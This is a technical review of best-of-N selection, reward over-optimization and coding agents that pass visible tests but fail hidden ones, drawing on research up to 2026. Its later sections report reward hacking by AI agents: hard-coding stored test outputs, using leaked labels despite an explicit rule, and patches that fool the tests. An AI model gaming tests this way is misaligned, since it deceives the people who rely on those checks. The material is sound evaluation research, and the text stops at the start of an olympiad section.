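Over-optimization is simple to describe when answers are either right or wrong, because best-of-n then succeeds if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this condition to predict how accuracy changes with N.

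In small pools, typical scores matter most. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct and q the chance that a correct candidate outscores a wrong one. With two candidates, best-of-n succeeds with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which exceeds p exactly when q is above one half. In very large pools, only the upper tails matter, meaning the rare, very high scores. The two conditions together give four phases:

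| Correct usually outscores wrong? | Whose scores reach higher in huge pools? | Typical accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| No | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| No | Wrong | Falls towards zero |

The third row is over-optimization. With normally distributed scores, it occurs when correct answers have the higher mean (μc > μw) but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σw > σc). The highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the larger σ eventually wins. Setting the two maxima equal gives a crossover at

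n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for the third phase seem common.

Their warning sign can be detected without knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 candidates, the system fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct candidates. If the other distribution has the larger spread and the pool has reached the estimated n*, the system stops sampling. With a reward model especially prone to over-optimization, this rule beat ordinary best-of-n where accuracy would have fallen with more candidates, and it used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy where more candidates kept helping.

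Accuracy can start falling long before the pool reaches n*. Suppose half the candidates are correct, with μc − μw = 1 and σc = 1. If σw = 1.5, n* is 7, and accuracy peaks at about that size. If σw = 1.25, n* is almost 3,000, but accuracy peaks at about 74% with 20 to 40 candidates and has fallen to 64% by n*. Yano and colleagues note that n* is where the two maxima meet, which need not be the best pool size. Fitting two groups also can't reveal that every candidate is wrong.

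### Pessimism about rare answers

Best-of-n can fail even when the average scoring error is small. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between an answer's score and its true quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the base model's answers to one prompt. Suppose the correct answer appears in 2% of samples and scores just below 1. One wrong answer appears in 0.1% of samples and scores 1, and every other answer correctly scores 0. Then ε² is about 0.001, but best-of-n selects the wrong answer whenever it is among the candidates. Best-of-n succeeds 60% of the time with 50 candidates, 82% with 150 and 37% with 1,000.

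Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this. They measure the loss, the difference in expected quality between an ideal choice and the system's choice. Apart from constants and a logarithm, and for large enough pools, best-of-n's loss is at most

C/N + √(Nε²).

C measures how rare good answers are. If only one answer is correct, C is one over its probability, or 50 in the example. The first term is the risk that the pool lacks a good answer. The second term follows because best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was in a single draw, so the mean squared error among winners is at most Nε². Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows like √(Nε²).

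Their remedy is *pessimism*, which means distrusting high scores on answers that the base model rarely gives. The algorithm gives each answer the weight

w = max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the weights average 1. It then samples candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. An answer's probability can grow by a factor of at most about 1/β, however large the pool. In the example, the correct answer and the overrated one get nearly equal weights, so the system returns them in proportion to how often the model writes them. With a small β, the wrong one comes out about 5% of the time.

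With the right β, the loss is of order √(Cε²), and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. But the right β depends on C and ε², which are usually unknown.

Huang and colleagues tested this with the Phi-3-Mini model, three sets of questions and four reward models. With up to 8,192 candidates, pessimism had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations, though many differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n lowered the base model's accuracy by 5.6% and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. The test gave pessimism an advantage, because pessimism used the best β while best-of-n had to use the full pool of candidates. They suspect that best-of-n with a well-chosen N is already nearly optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

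### Hedging by finding the peak

If some true ratings are available, a system can estimate the best pool size directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true ratings and estimates the average true quality r(u) at each score percentile u. The expected quality of best-of-n is then the average of r(u) over the winner's density:

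quality(N) = ∫ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

HedgeTune finds the number of candidates, N, at which the derivative of the success rate is zero. If candidates between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the learned score are correct 80% of the time and all others are wrong, choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates has a success rate of 0.8 × (0.99^N − 0.9^N). This peaks at 56% with 25 candidates, then falls to 29% with 100 and almost zero with 1,000.

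The same method can tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks from the pool at random but favours high scores. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences, some with 25% of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true reward where over-optimization occurred.

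Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that quality either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point. They state it for any bounded true quality, which is too broad. If answers are correct only when their scores fall between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, best-of-n succeeds 20% of the time with one candidate, 24% with two, 4% with ten and 63% with a thousand, which gives two turning points. The theorem does hold when true quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it. If the pattern may be more complicated, computing the whole curve is safer than stopping at the first zero.

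### Best-of-Majority

The guarantees so far concern a single returned answer. Di and colleagues model the full problem of choosing k submissions from N candidates, where only the best submission counts. They assume that exactly one answer has quality 1, and that the mean squared error of the scores for this prompt is at most ε². C is again one over the correct answer's probability. Their rule, Best-of-Majority, has three steps:

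1. Generate N candidates and count how often each answer appears.
2. Discard answers whose share of the pool is below a threshold α.
3. Submit the k remaining answers with the highest scores.

An answer doesn't need a majority, despite the name. The theorem sets the required share of samples at α = 3/(4C), which is 1.5% if the correct answer has a 2% chance of being sampled.

The rule combines frequency and score because either can fail alone. Voting can fail even when the votes are weighted by exact scores. Suppose ten wrong answers each appear 5% of the time and score 0.5, while the correct answer appears 2% of the time and scores 1. Multiplying frequency by score gives each wrong answer 0.025 and the correct one 0.02, so a system limited to ten submissions uses them all on wrong answers. Sampling more candidates makes this outcome more certain.

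Best-of-n fails when rare answers get scores that are too high. Filling all k submissions with such answers takes k separate scoring mistakes within the same total error, so extra submissions help. For N above C and C at least 2k, Di and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n's loss is at least of order min{1, √(ε²N/k)}. They prove that Best-of-Majority's loss, with a large enough pool, is at most of order √(ε²C/k), up to logarithmic factors, plus the error in the correct answer's own score. No rule can improve on that order in every case.

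With ε² = 0.001, C = 50 and N = 1,000, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the error at the correct answer, the expressions give:

| Submissions (k) | Best-of-n: min{1, √(ε²N/k)} | Best-of-Majority: √(ε²C/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

The first column shows how badly best-of-n can do in the worst case, and the second gives an upper limit on how badly Best-of-Majority can do. Neither predicts actual failure rates. The second column requires N ≥ 16C·log(kC/ε²), which is about 8,700 candidates for k = 1 and 10,500 for k = 10. A system using best-of-n could choose a smaller pool. With N close to C, the two expressions are about equal, but Di and colleagues leave open whether best-of-n can achieve that loss when k is above 1.

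The proof has two parts. First, in a large enough pool, the filter almost certainly keeps the correct answer and drops every answer with a probability below 1/(4C). Second, if the system doesn't submit the correct answer, it submitted k others that scored at least as high. Suppose all k are worse than the correct answer by at least δ, and the correct answer's score is exact. Then the reward model overrated each of them by at least δ. Each passed the filter, so each has a probability of at least 1/(4C), and together they contribute at least kδ²/(4C) to the mean squared error. The mean squared error is at most ε², so δ is at most √(4Cε²/k).

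When answers are simply right or wrong, the same reasoning gives a stronger result in this example. Once the filter has worked, even a single submission must succeed. A surviving wrong answer can outscore the correct one only if the errors in their scores add up to at least 1. Because the two answers have probabilities of at least 0.5% and 2%, that would require a mean squared error of at least 0.004, four times the assumed value.

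The filter itself needs a large pool. Among 1,000 candidates, the correct answer appears 20 times on average and must appear at least 15 times to pass the filter. It falls short about 10% of the time. With 10,000 candidates, it almost never falls short.

Di and colleagues tested the rule with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a reward model trained for mathematics. They grouped mathematically equivalent answers and gave each group its average score. These are the success rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, with 500 candidates per problem:

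| Rule | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Voting | 86.4% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.5% | 86.8% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 1.5% | 87.4% | 89.4% | 89.8% |

With one submission, Best-of-Majority clearly beat best-of-n but solved only two to five more problems than voting. With ten submissions, the rules performed almost equally. The higher threshold did better with one submission and worse with ten, when rarer answers become worth trying. On the harder 2024 AIME problems, best-of-n tended to get worse as the pool grew from 100 to 2,000 candidates. Best-of-Majority held steady and beat both other rules from 200 candidates on.

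### When several answers are correct

Assuming a unique correct answer works for a problem with a numerical solution, but not for one that accepts several answers. Suppose 2% of candidates are correct, split evenly among four answers. Each answer makes up only 0.5% of candidates, so the filter with α = 1.5% will almost certainly discard all four.

Lowering α to account for such rare answers means using C = 200 instead of 50. The required pool then grows more than fourfold, and the loss expression for k = 1 doubles from 0.22 to 0.45. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the system needs only one of the four answers. Di and colleagues leave open the case of several correct answers.

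For essays or long programs, almost every candidate is different, so a frequency threshold above 1/N can discard the entire pool. The system has to group equivalent candidates first, and the theorem doesn't cover mistakes in the grouping.

The system also has to choose α without knowing C. A threshold that suits an easy problem can remove the only correct answer to a hard one.

### Judges that cannot separate answers to one prompt

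All these guarantees depend on how accurate the scores are for each prompt, but evaluations of a judge (a language model that scores answers) often pool answers to many prompts. A judge can do well on such a test by giving higher scores to answers from prompts that tend to get good ones, even if its scores don't identify the best answer to a given prompt.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Compared with choosing at random, choosing by the judge's scores achieved 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, but they don't help in choosing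 between answers to the same prompt.

The judge also gave only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Asking it to compare two answers directly reduced ties and raised the share of the possible gain it achieved from 21% to 61% when choosing between two, though 500 of the 7,000 pairs in that test were easy. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

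Easy candidates can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain captured rose to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. Rescaling the scores to match the reference also improved the overall correlation, but it didn't improve the choices because it left the order of the answers almost unchanged.

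Stronger judges did better. On a smaller set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts, and choosing by them captured 69% of the possible gain. But most of the answers in these tests came from different models or instructions, whereas best-of-n usually chooses among samples from one model. In a pilot with 24 prompts and samples from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but choosing by the judge captured only 2% of the possible gain.

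## 2024–2026: passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

A learned score can mislead in a large pool, but a test either passes or fails, so a system with tests might seem able to improve simply by generating more programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known results for this approach. It tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that each need a change to one file, with up to 250 attempts per issue. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, and 56% were solved by at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system solved 43%.

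Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with this cheap model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. The benefit of extra attempts mostly disappeared when no tests were available. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples on MATH problems raised the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but when voting or reward models chose the answer, accuracy rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

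The 56% is a pass@250, so N and k are both 250. The same tests identified the successful patch and graded it, and a developer with 250 patches for a new issue doesn't have those tests. Submitting 250 patches also gives the grader many chances to accept a wrong one.

### How often a survivor is correct

Suppose the system has only a weaker visible check and may submit one candidate. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct. Let τ be the chance that the check accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A share pτ of all candidates are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass, so

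survivor precision = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

In the example of a thousand candidates and sixty survivors, p is 1%, τ is 100% and f is 50/990, or about 5%, which gives the same one in six as before.

The number of candidates, N, does not appear in the formula. If a system generates programs for one task until one passes, each new program has the same p, τ and f as the ones before it. A program that passes on the 500th attempt is therefore no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the fifth. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the system has something to submit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes this as

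success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s = pτ + (1 − p)f is the chance that a candidate passes. In the example, s is 6%. Success is 1% with one candidate, 7.7% with ten and 16.6% with a hundred, and it can never exceed 16.7%.

This limit applies to a single random pick from the survivors, so more submissions or clustering can exceed it. Raising the precision itself requires better candidates or a check with a lower f/τ.

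The limit may not show up in experiments with few candidates. Iyengar shows that if a check accepts a fraction f of wrong programs, false positives reduce the success rate by at most N × f with N candidates. If f is 0.1%, the reduction is at most one percentage point with ten candidates, but with a thousand the bound reaches 100 points and no longer guarantees anything.

### Why precision falls across a set of tasks

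Precision stays constant on each task, but its average over all submissions can fall as N grows. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 80%, and half are hard, with p = 1%. The tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. A survivor is then correct 99% of the time on an easy task and 17% of the time on a hard one. If the system submits the first program that passes, and nothing if none of its N programs does, the results are:

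| Candidates per task (N) | Tasks with a correct submission | Tasks with a wrong submission | Share of submissions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 3.0% | 93% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 5.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 53.2% | 19.7% | 73% |
| 100 | 57.8% | 42.1% | 58% |

After a few attempts, nearly every easy task has a candidate that passes the visible tests. After that, new passing candidates come almost entirely from hard tasks, and most of them are wrong. Going from 10 to 100 candidates raises correct submissions by 4.5 percentage points and wrong ones by 22.

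Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this effect in real models. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the visible check and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites as the hidden grader. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama, Phi-3, Cohere's Command family, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B, CodeT5+ and two generations of CodeGen. Most wrote 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

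Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the extended ones. For some models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, however much compute it uses.

The effect came largely from the many tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. When Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the false positives, they found logical errors, unhandled special cases such as an empty list, and programs too slow for large inputs. False positives also followed the requested naming and commenting conventions less often than correct programs did.

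### What a wrong submission costs

Most studies of repeated sampling count a wrong submission and no submission as equally bad. In practice a subtle bug can be much worse than no program at all. If a correct submission is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, submitting a survivor pays on average only when

precision > c / (1 + c).

For c = 1 the precision must exceed 50%, and for c = 4 it must exceed 80%. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a system that treats all tasks alike does best with two candidates per task when c = 1 and with one when c = 4. With ten candidates and c = 4, it does worse than a system that never submits.

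Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on their HumanEval programs with c set to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they treated computing as free. When c was high enough, the best number was zero. When c was low, the Code Llama and Command models could make many more attempts before the losses outweighed the gains, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference. They also had no data on what c is in real software projects, so their results show how sensitive the best number of attempts is to c but don't give a general rule.

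### Dividing computing between candidates and checks

A system with a fixed budget can use it to generate more candidates or to check them more carefully. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes this choice using a pilot, usually of 32 candidates per task with known verdicts. It estimates how p, τ and f vary across tasks, predicts the success rate of each way of using the budget, and picks the one with the highest rate. Iyengar tested it on public data from seven benchmarks, calibrating on half the tasks and scoring the choice on the other half.

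Extra checking helps only if it lowers f/τ, the acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for correct ones. In one test, a language model judged each answer, and the system used either one judgment or the majority of nine, each drawn from a set of eight judges. On MATH-500, using nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so f/τ rose slightly and the success rate hardly changed. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using nine judgments cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidates, this added 4.8 points to the success rate.

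Fixed rules therefore do badly on at least one benchmark. When each judgment used as much compute as a candidate, always taking one judgment scored 0.1 points below the best choice in hindsight on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below it on GPQA. Always taking nine scored 1.7 points below it on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. SPLIT came within 0.1 points of the best choice on both.

SPLIT's record is less clear with real tests. On programming problems from CodeContests, it scored only 0.3 points higher than the simple rule of always using the strongest model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The best version of SPLIT also depends on the data. The pilot needs correct verdicts too, so a system without a reliable grader has to get them some other way.

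### When an agent can see which tests fail

So far, a failed test has only removed a candidate. A coding agent instead reads the failures, edits its program and runs the tests again. The chance f that a wrong program passes is then no longer fixed, because the agent edits the program to pass the tests that failed.

A program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones for three reasons:

- It may be a chance survivor. The lazy Backspace program, which only checks whether one string ends in the other, would pass the example test even if its writer had never seen that test.
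- The agent may have fitted the program to the tests through feedback. If it learns that "abc" and "a" should give YES, it may add a rule that handles that pair and few others, while honestly trying to fix the program.
- The agent may exploit the tests deliberately, for example by storing the expected outputs and printing them.

All three cases can produce the same gap between visible and hidden scores, so telling them apart requires reading the code and often the agent's notes.

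Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, published in May 2026, measured this difference on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time, and hidden tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test may ask for both in one query. A reference program passes both sets. The gap is

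gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

They ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot and MiniMax. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points with each of three search methods.

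Larger tasks had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit had an R² of 0.21, so size is only a rough guide to the gap.

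In the most extreme case they describe, Codex had to write a C compiler. One attempt produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method kept the candidate with the highest visible score, so it selected the table over the real compiler.

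Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, programs failed because their features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

Part of the difference that Zhao and colleagues call a "reward hacking gap" is unfinished work. Combining features is harder than implementing each one, so an agent that isn't cheating can still do better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. It barely changed on several other tasks. Better feedback seems to help when the agent can do the work but hasn't detected that something is missing.

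A compiler developed without SpecBench's tests also did worse on the hidden ones, passing 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs. Almost all the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs, and that suite did not test whether it rejected them.

More search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, measured this in code optimization. Agents tried to speed up short programs for graphics processors (KernelBench) or to improve solutions to scheduling and packing problems (ALE-Bench). The table gives the share of tasks on which the visible score improved and the hidden one did not:

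| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

On KernelBench, the gap between the visible and hidden success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. These rates also include honest failures, because the hidden score is the training speed of a whole model, and a real improvement to one small part may be too small to affect it.

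### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents a chance to cheat that they could easily ignore. An agent trains a prediction model on a table of data, sees the model's score on a public test set and tries to improve it. A second test set stays hidden. Each of the three kinds of task contains a shortcut that works only on the public set.

In one kind, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and the number to predict is

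target = learnable signal + entity offset + noise.

The offset can't be predicted from the other columns. But the same entities appear in the training and public test data, so an agent can estimate an entity's target by averaging its training rows. This doesn't work on the hidden set, which contains new entities. In another kind of task, the public test rows are near-copies of training rows. In the last kind, the labels are coin flips, so no agent can beat 50% except by chance.

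Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each. The instructions always forbade training on the public test labels. In half of the runs, the prompt only asked for the best score. In the other half, it also said that gains from leaks, duplicates or overlapping entities didn't count. Two language models judged whether each submitted solution was an exploit, and the table gives the average of their verdicts. The last column covers only the runs that both judges called exploits.

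| Agent's model | Exploits, plain prompt | Exploits, prompt with validity rule | Exploits where the agent questioned its own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 1.1% |
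| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 0% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

The results with the validity rule are the better evidence of cheating. Under the plain prompt, averaging an entity's training rows may be a good-faith attempt to do what the user asked. The rule explicitly forbids this, yet adding it lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The reduction was statistically clear only for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

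The rule also changed what agents wrote about their solutions more than the solutions themselves. Among pairs of matching runs where the agent took the shortcut under both prompts, it openly questioned the method in 9.7% of cases under the plain prompt and 26.5% with the rule. Asking agents to record whether each experiment was valid didn't reduce exploits either. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, 56.3% were exploits with this request and 55.6% without it.

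Judges gave far fewer "exploit" verdicts on the coin-flip task (16.3%) than on the tasks with overlapping entities (82.5%) or near-copies (72.5%). Agents often read the forbidden labels in the coin-flip task too, but the judges counted a run as an exploit only if the submitted solution used the leak. The three tasks are artificial, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary data analysis.

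### Choosing a patch on SWE-bench

A system that repairs software can use two kinds of test to choose a patch. *Regression tests* are the tests already in the project. They show whether a patch breaks something that used to work, but not whether it fixes the issue. For example, a patch that changes nothing passes every regression test that the original program passed. The system therefore also needs a test that reproduces the issue, and usually has to write one itself.

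*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) checked how far machine-written tests can be trusted by running them on patches from Agentless, an automatic repair system, for 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, patches for 229 issues passed the generated tests, but 50 of those patches, or 21.8%, failed either the hidden tests or the project's older ones. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. Regression tests would catch the patches that fail the older tests, but not those that fail only the hidden ones.

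Generated tests can also reject correct patches. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known bad patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the project's own fix, 65 rejected it. A developer who already has a correct fix can use it to find and discard such tests, but a system still looking for the fix can't, and may discard its best candidate instead.

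The alternative is a learned scorer that reads the patch and estimates the probability that it is correct. Iyengar studied one on 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, with 22 attempts per issue by a 32-billion-parameter agent. A single attempt solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting that attempt only when the scorer gave it a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the share solved to 25.1%.

The drop follows from the formulas above. With one candidate, the success rate is p without a filter and pτ with a filter, so filtering can't raise it. Here the scorer rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches, and the system had no other patch to submit. Filtering a single patch makes sense only if a wrong submission is penalized. With more candidates, the system can reject some correct ones and still have others to submit. SPLIT selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter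 one for four or more. It finished an average of 0.3 points below the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.6 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.6 for no filter.

Part of the scorer's overall accuracy also came from telling easy issues from hard ones, a problem Landesberg also found in judges of ordinary text. A correct patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time across all issues, but 75% of the time when both were for the same issue. No scorer can help when every candidate patch is wrong, and there were 26 issues out of 500 that none of 175 systems submitted to the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved.

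Published scores often don't separate the agent's performance from the effect of the selection rule. *SWE-rebench* (2025) notes that retries, best-of-n and validation loops strongly influence SWE-bench results. It also warns that, because teams report their own scores, a pass@N can be presented as a pass@1, or a system can use information from the final tests.

### Hidden tests that accept wrong patches

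The hidden tests on SWE-bench are themselves incomplete. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) summarizes an audit called UTBoost, which found that agents could pass without fixing the issue on 5.3% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% in SWE-bench Lite. Later audits found many more problems, partly because they examined each patch individually.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks by recent models, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each attempt, a model compares the patch with the task's instructions and writes tests for requirements the patch may violate. The audit keeps only tests that the reference solution passes. If the patch fails one of these, another model checks whether the instructions required the tested behaviour. The audit rejected 1,545 attempts (34.4%),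 which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

One rejected patch had to produce a compressed file smaller than another. The official test compared only the lengths, and the patch cut off the end of the file whenever it was too long, which made the file impossible to open. Other patches overlooked a case that the official tests didn't cover.

Rajan asked instead how easily a model could fool the tests if it tried. The model saw the issue, the tests and part of the reference fix, and had to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Rajan counted a passing patch only if it behaved differently from the reference fix when run. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, or 32.0% when it could not see the reference fix. Some of these patches may be acceptable alternatives to the reference fix. If only differences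 on inputs that the issue describes are counted, the three rates fall to 8.2%, 21.8% and 10.2%.

The two audits seem to conflict on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark. Rajan reports that Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. But 542 of the 1,344, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models screened those differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review by a model then found 12 of the 47 wrong and 20 harmless, and left 15 undecided.

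Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which differences count as errors, although the audits also covered different attempts. Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound by design, and the 43.5% depends on a model's reading of what the instructions imply, so neither is a settled error rate. Having the projects' own developers judge a sample of these patches would help more than another automatic audit.

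Wrong patches that pass their tests can also end up in training data. Rajan ran 873 patches that had passed their tests, all from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. A model review classified 6.9% as wrong fixes. One patch detected the random numbers the test would use and returned answers from a stored table.

Carefully repairing a benchmark helps but doesn't remove the problem. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Tests that check scientific results held up better. An agent with up to an hour per task failed to get an invalid solution past the graders on any of 61 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science.

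### Do stronger models close the gap?

Several results suggest that stronger models are less likely to pass visible tests and then fail hidden ones. In the HumanEval and MBPP experiments, programs that survived testing were more often correct when they came from stronger models. Fewer Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches than GPT-4o patches passed generated tests and then failed others. On SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results, though even the strongest model had a gap.

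A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna 7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, with a steady rise across 17 models. Iyengar presents this as confirming the result of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two measures are different. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises.

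A stronger model's wrong programs can pass the visible tests more often even though its passing programs are more likely to be correct, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass the visible tests, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. If the strong model moved to tasks where it is right only 10% of the time, and 31% of its wrong programs still passed, only 26% of its passing programs would be correct. It is unknown whether wrong programs would pass that often on harder tasks, but users do tend to give better models harder work.

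For reward models, Iyengar could remove most of this effect by setting a separate threshold for each model that writes answers. A fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to adjust, so its makers have to add tests as the models improve.

Greater ability doesn't reliably make agents more honest either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest exploit rate in BaitBench, and the same kind of agent could often describe the shortcut it was taking. Rajan's stronger attacker also fooled the tests on more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one. Rajan told the models to cheat, so that experiment measures their ability to cheat, while BaitBench measures whether they choose to when the goal is a higher score.

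## 2024–2026: fifty submissions at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, three on each of two five-hour days. Each problem has several subtasks, which carry their own points and often have easier limits. For example, one subtask might limit a list to 100 elements so that a slow but correct program can earn its points.

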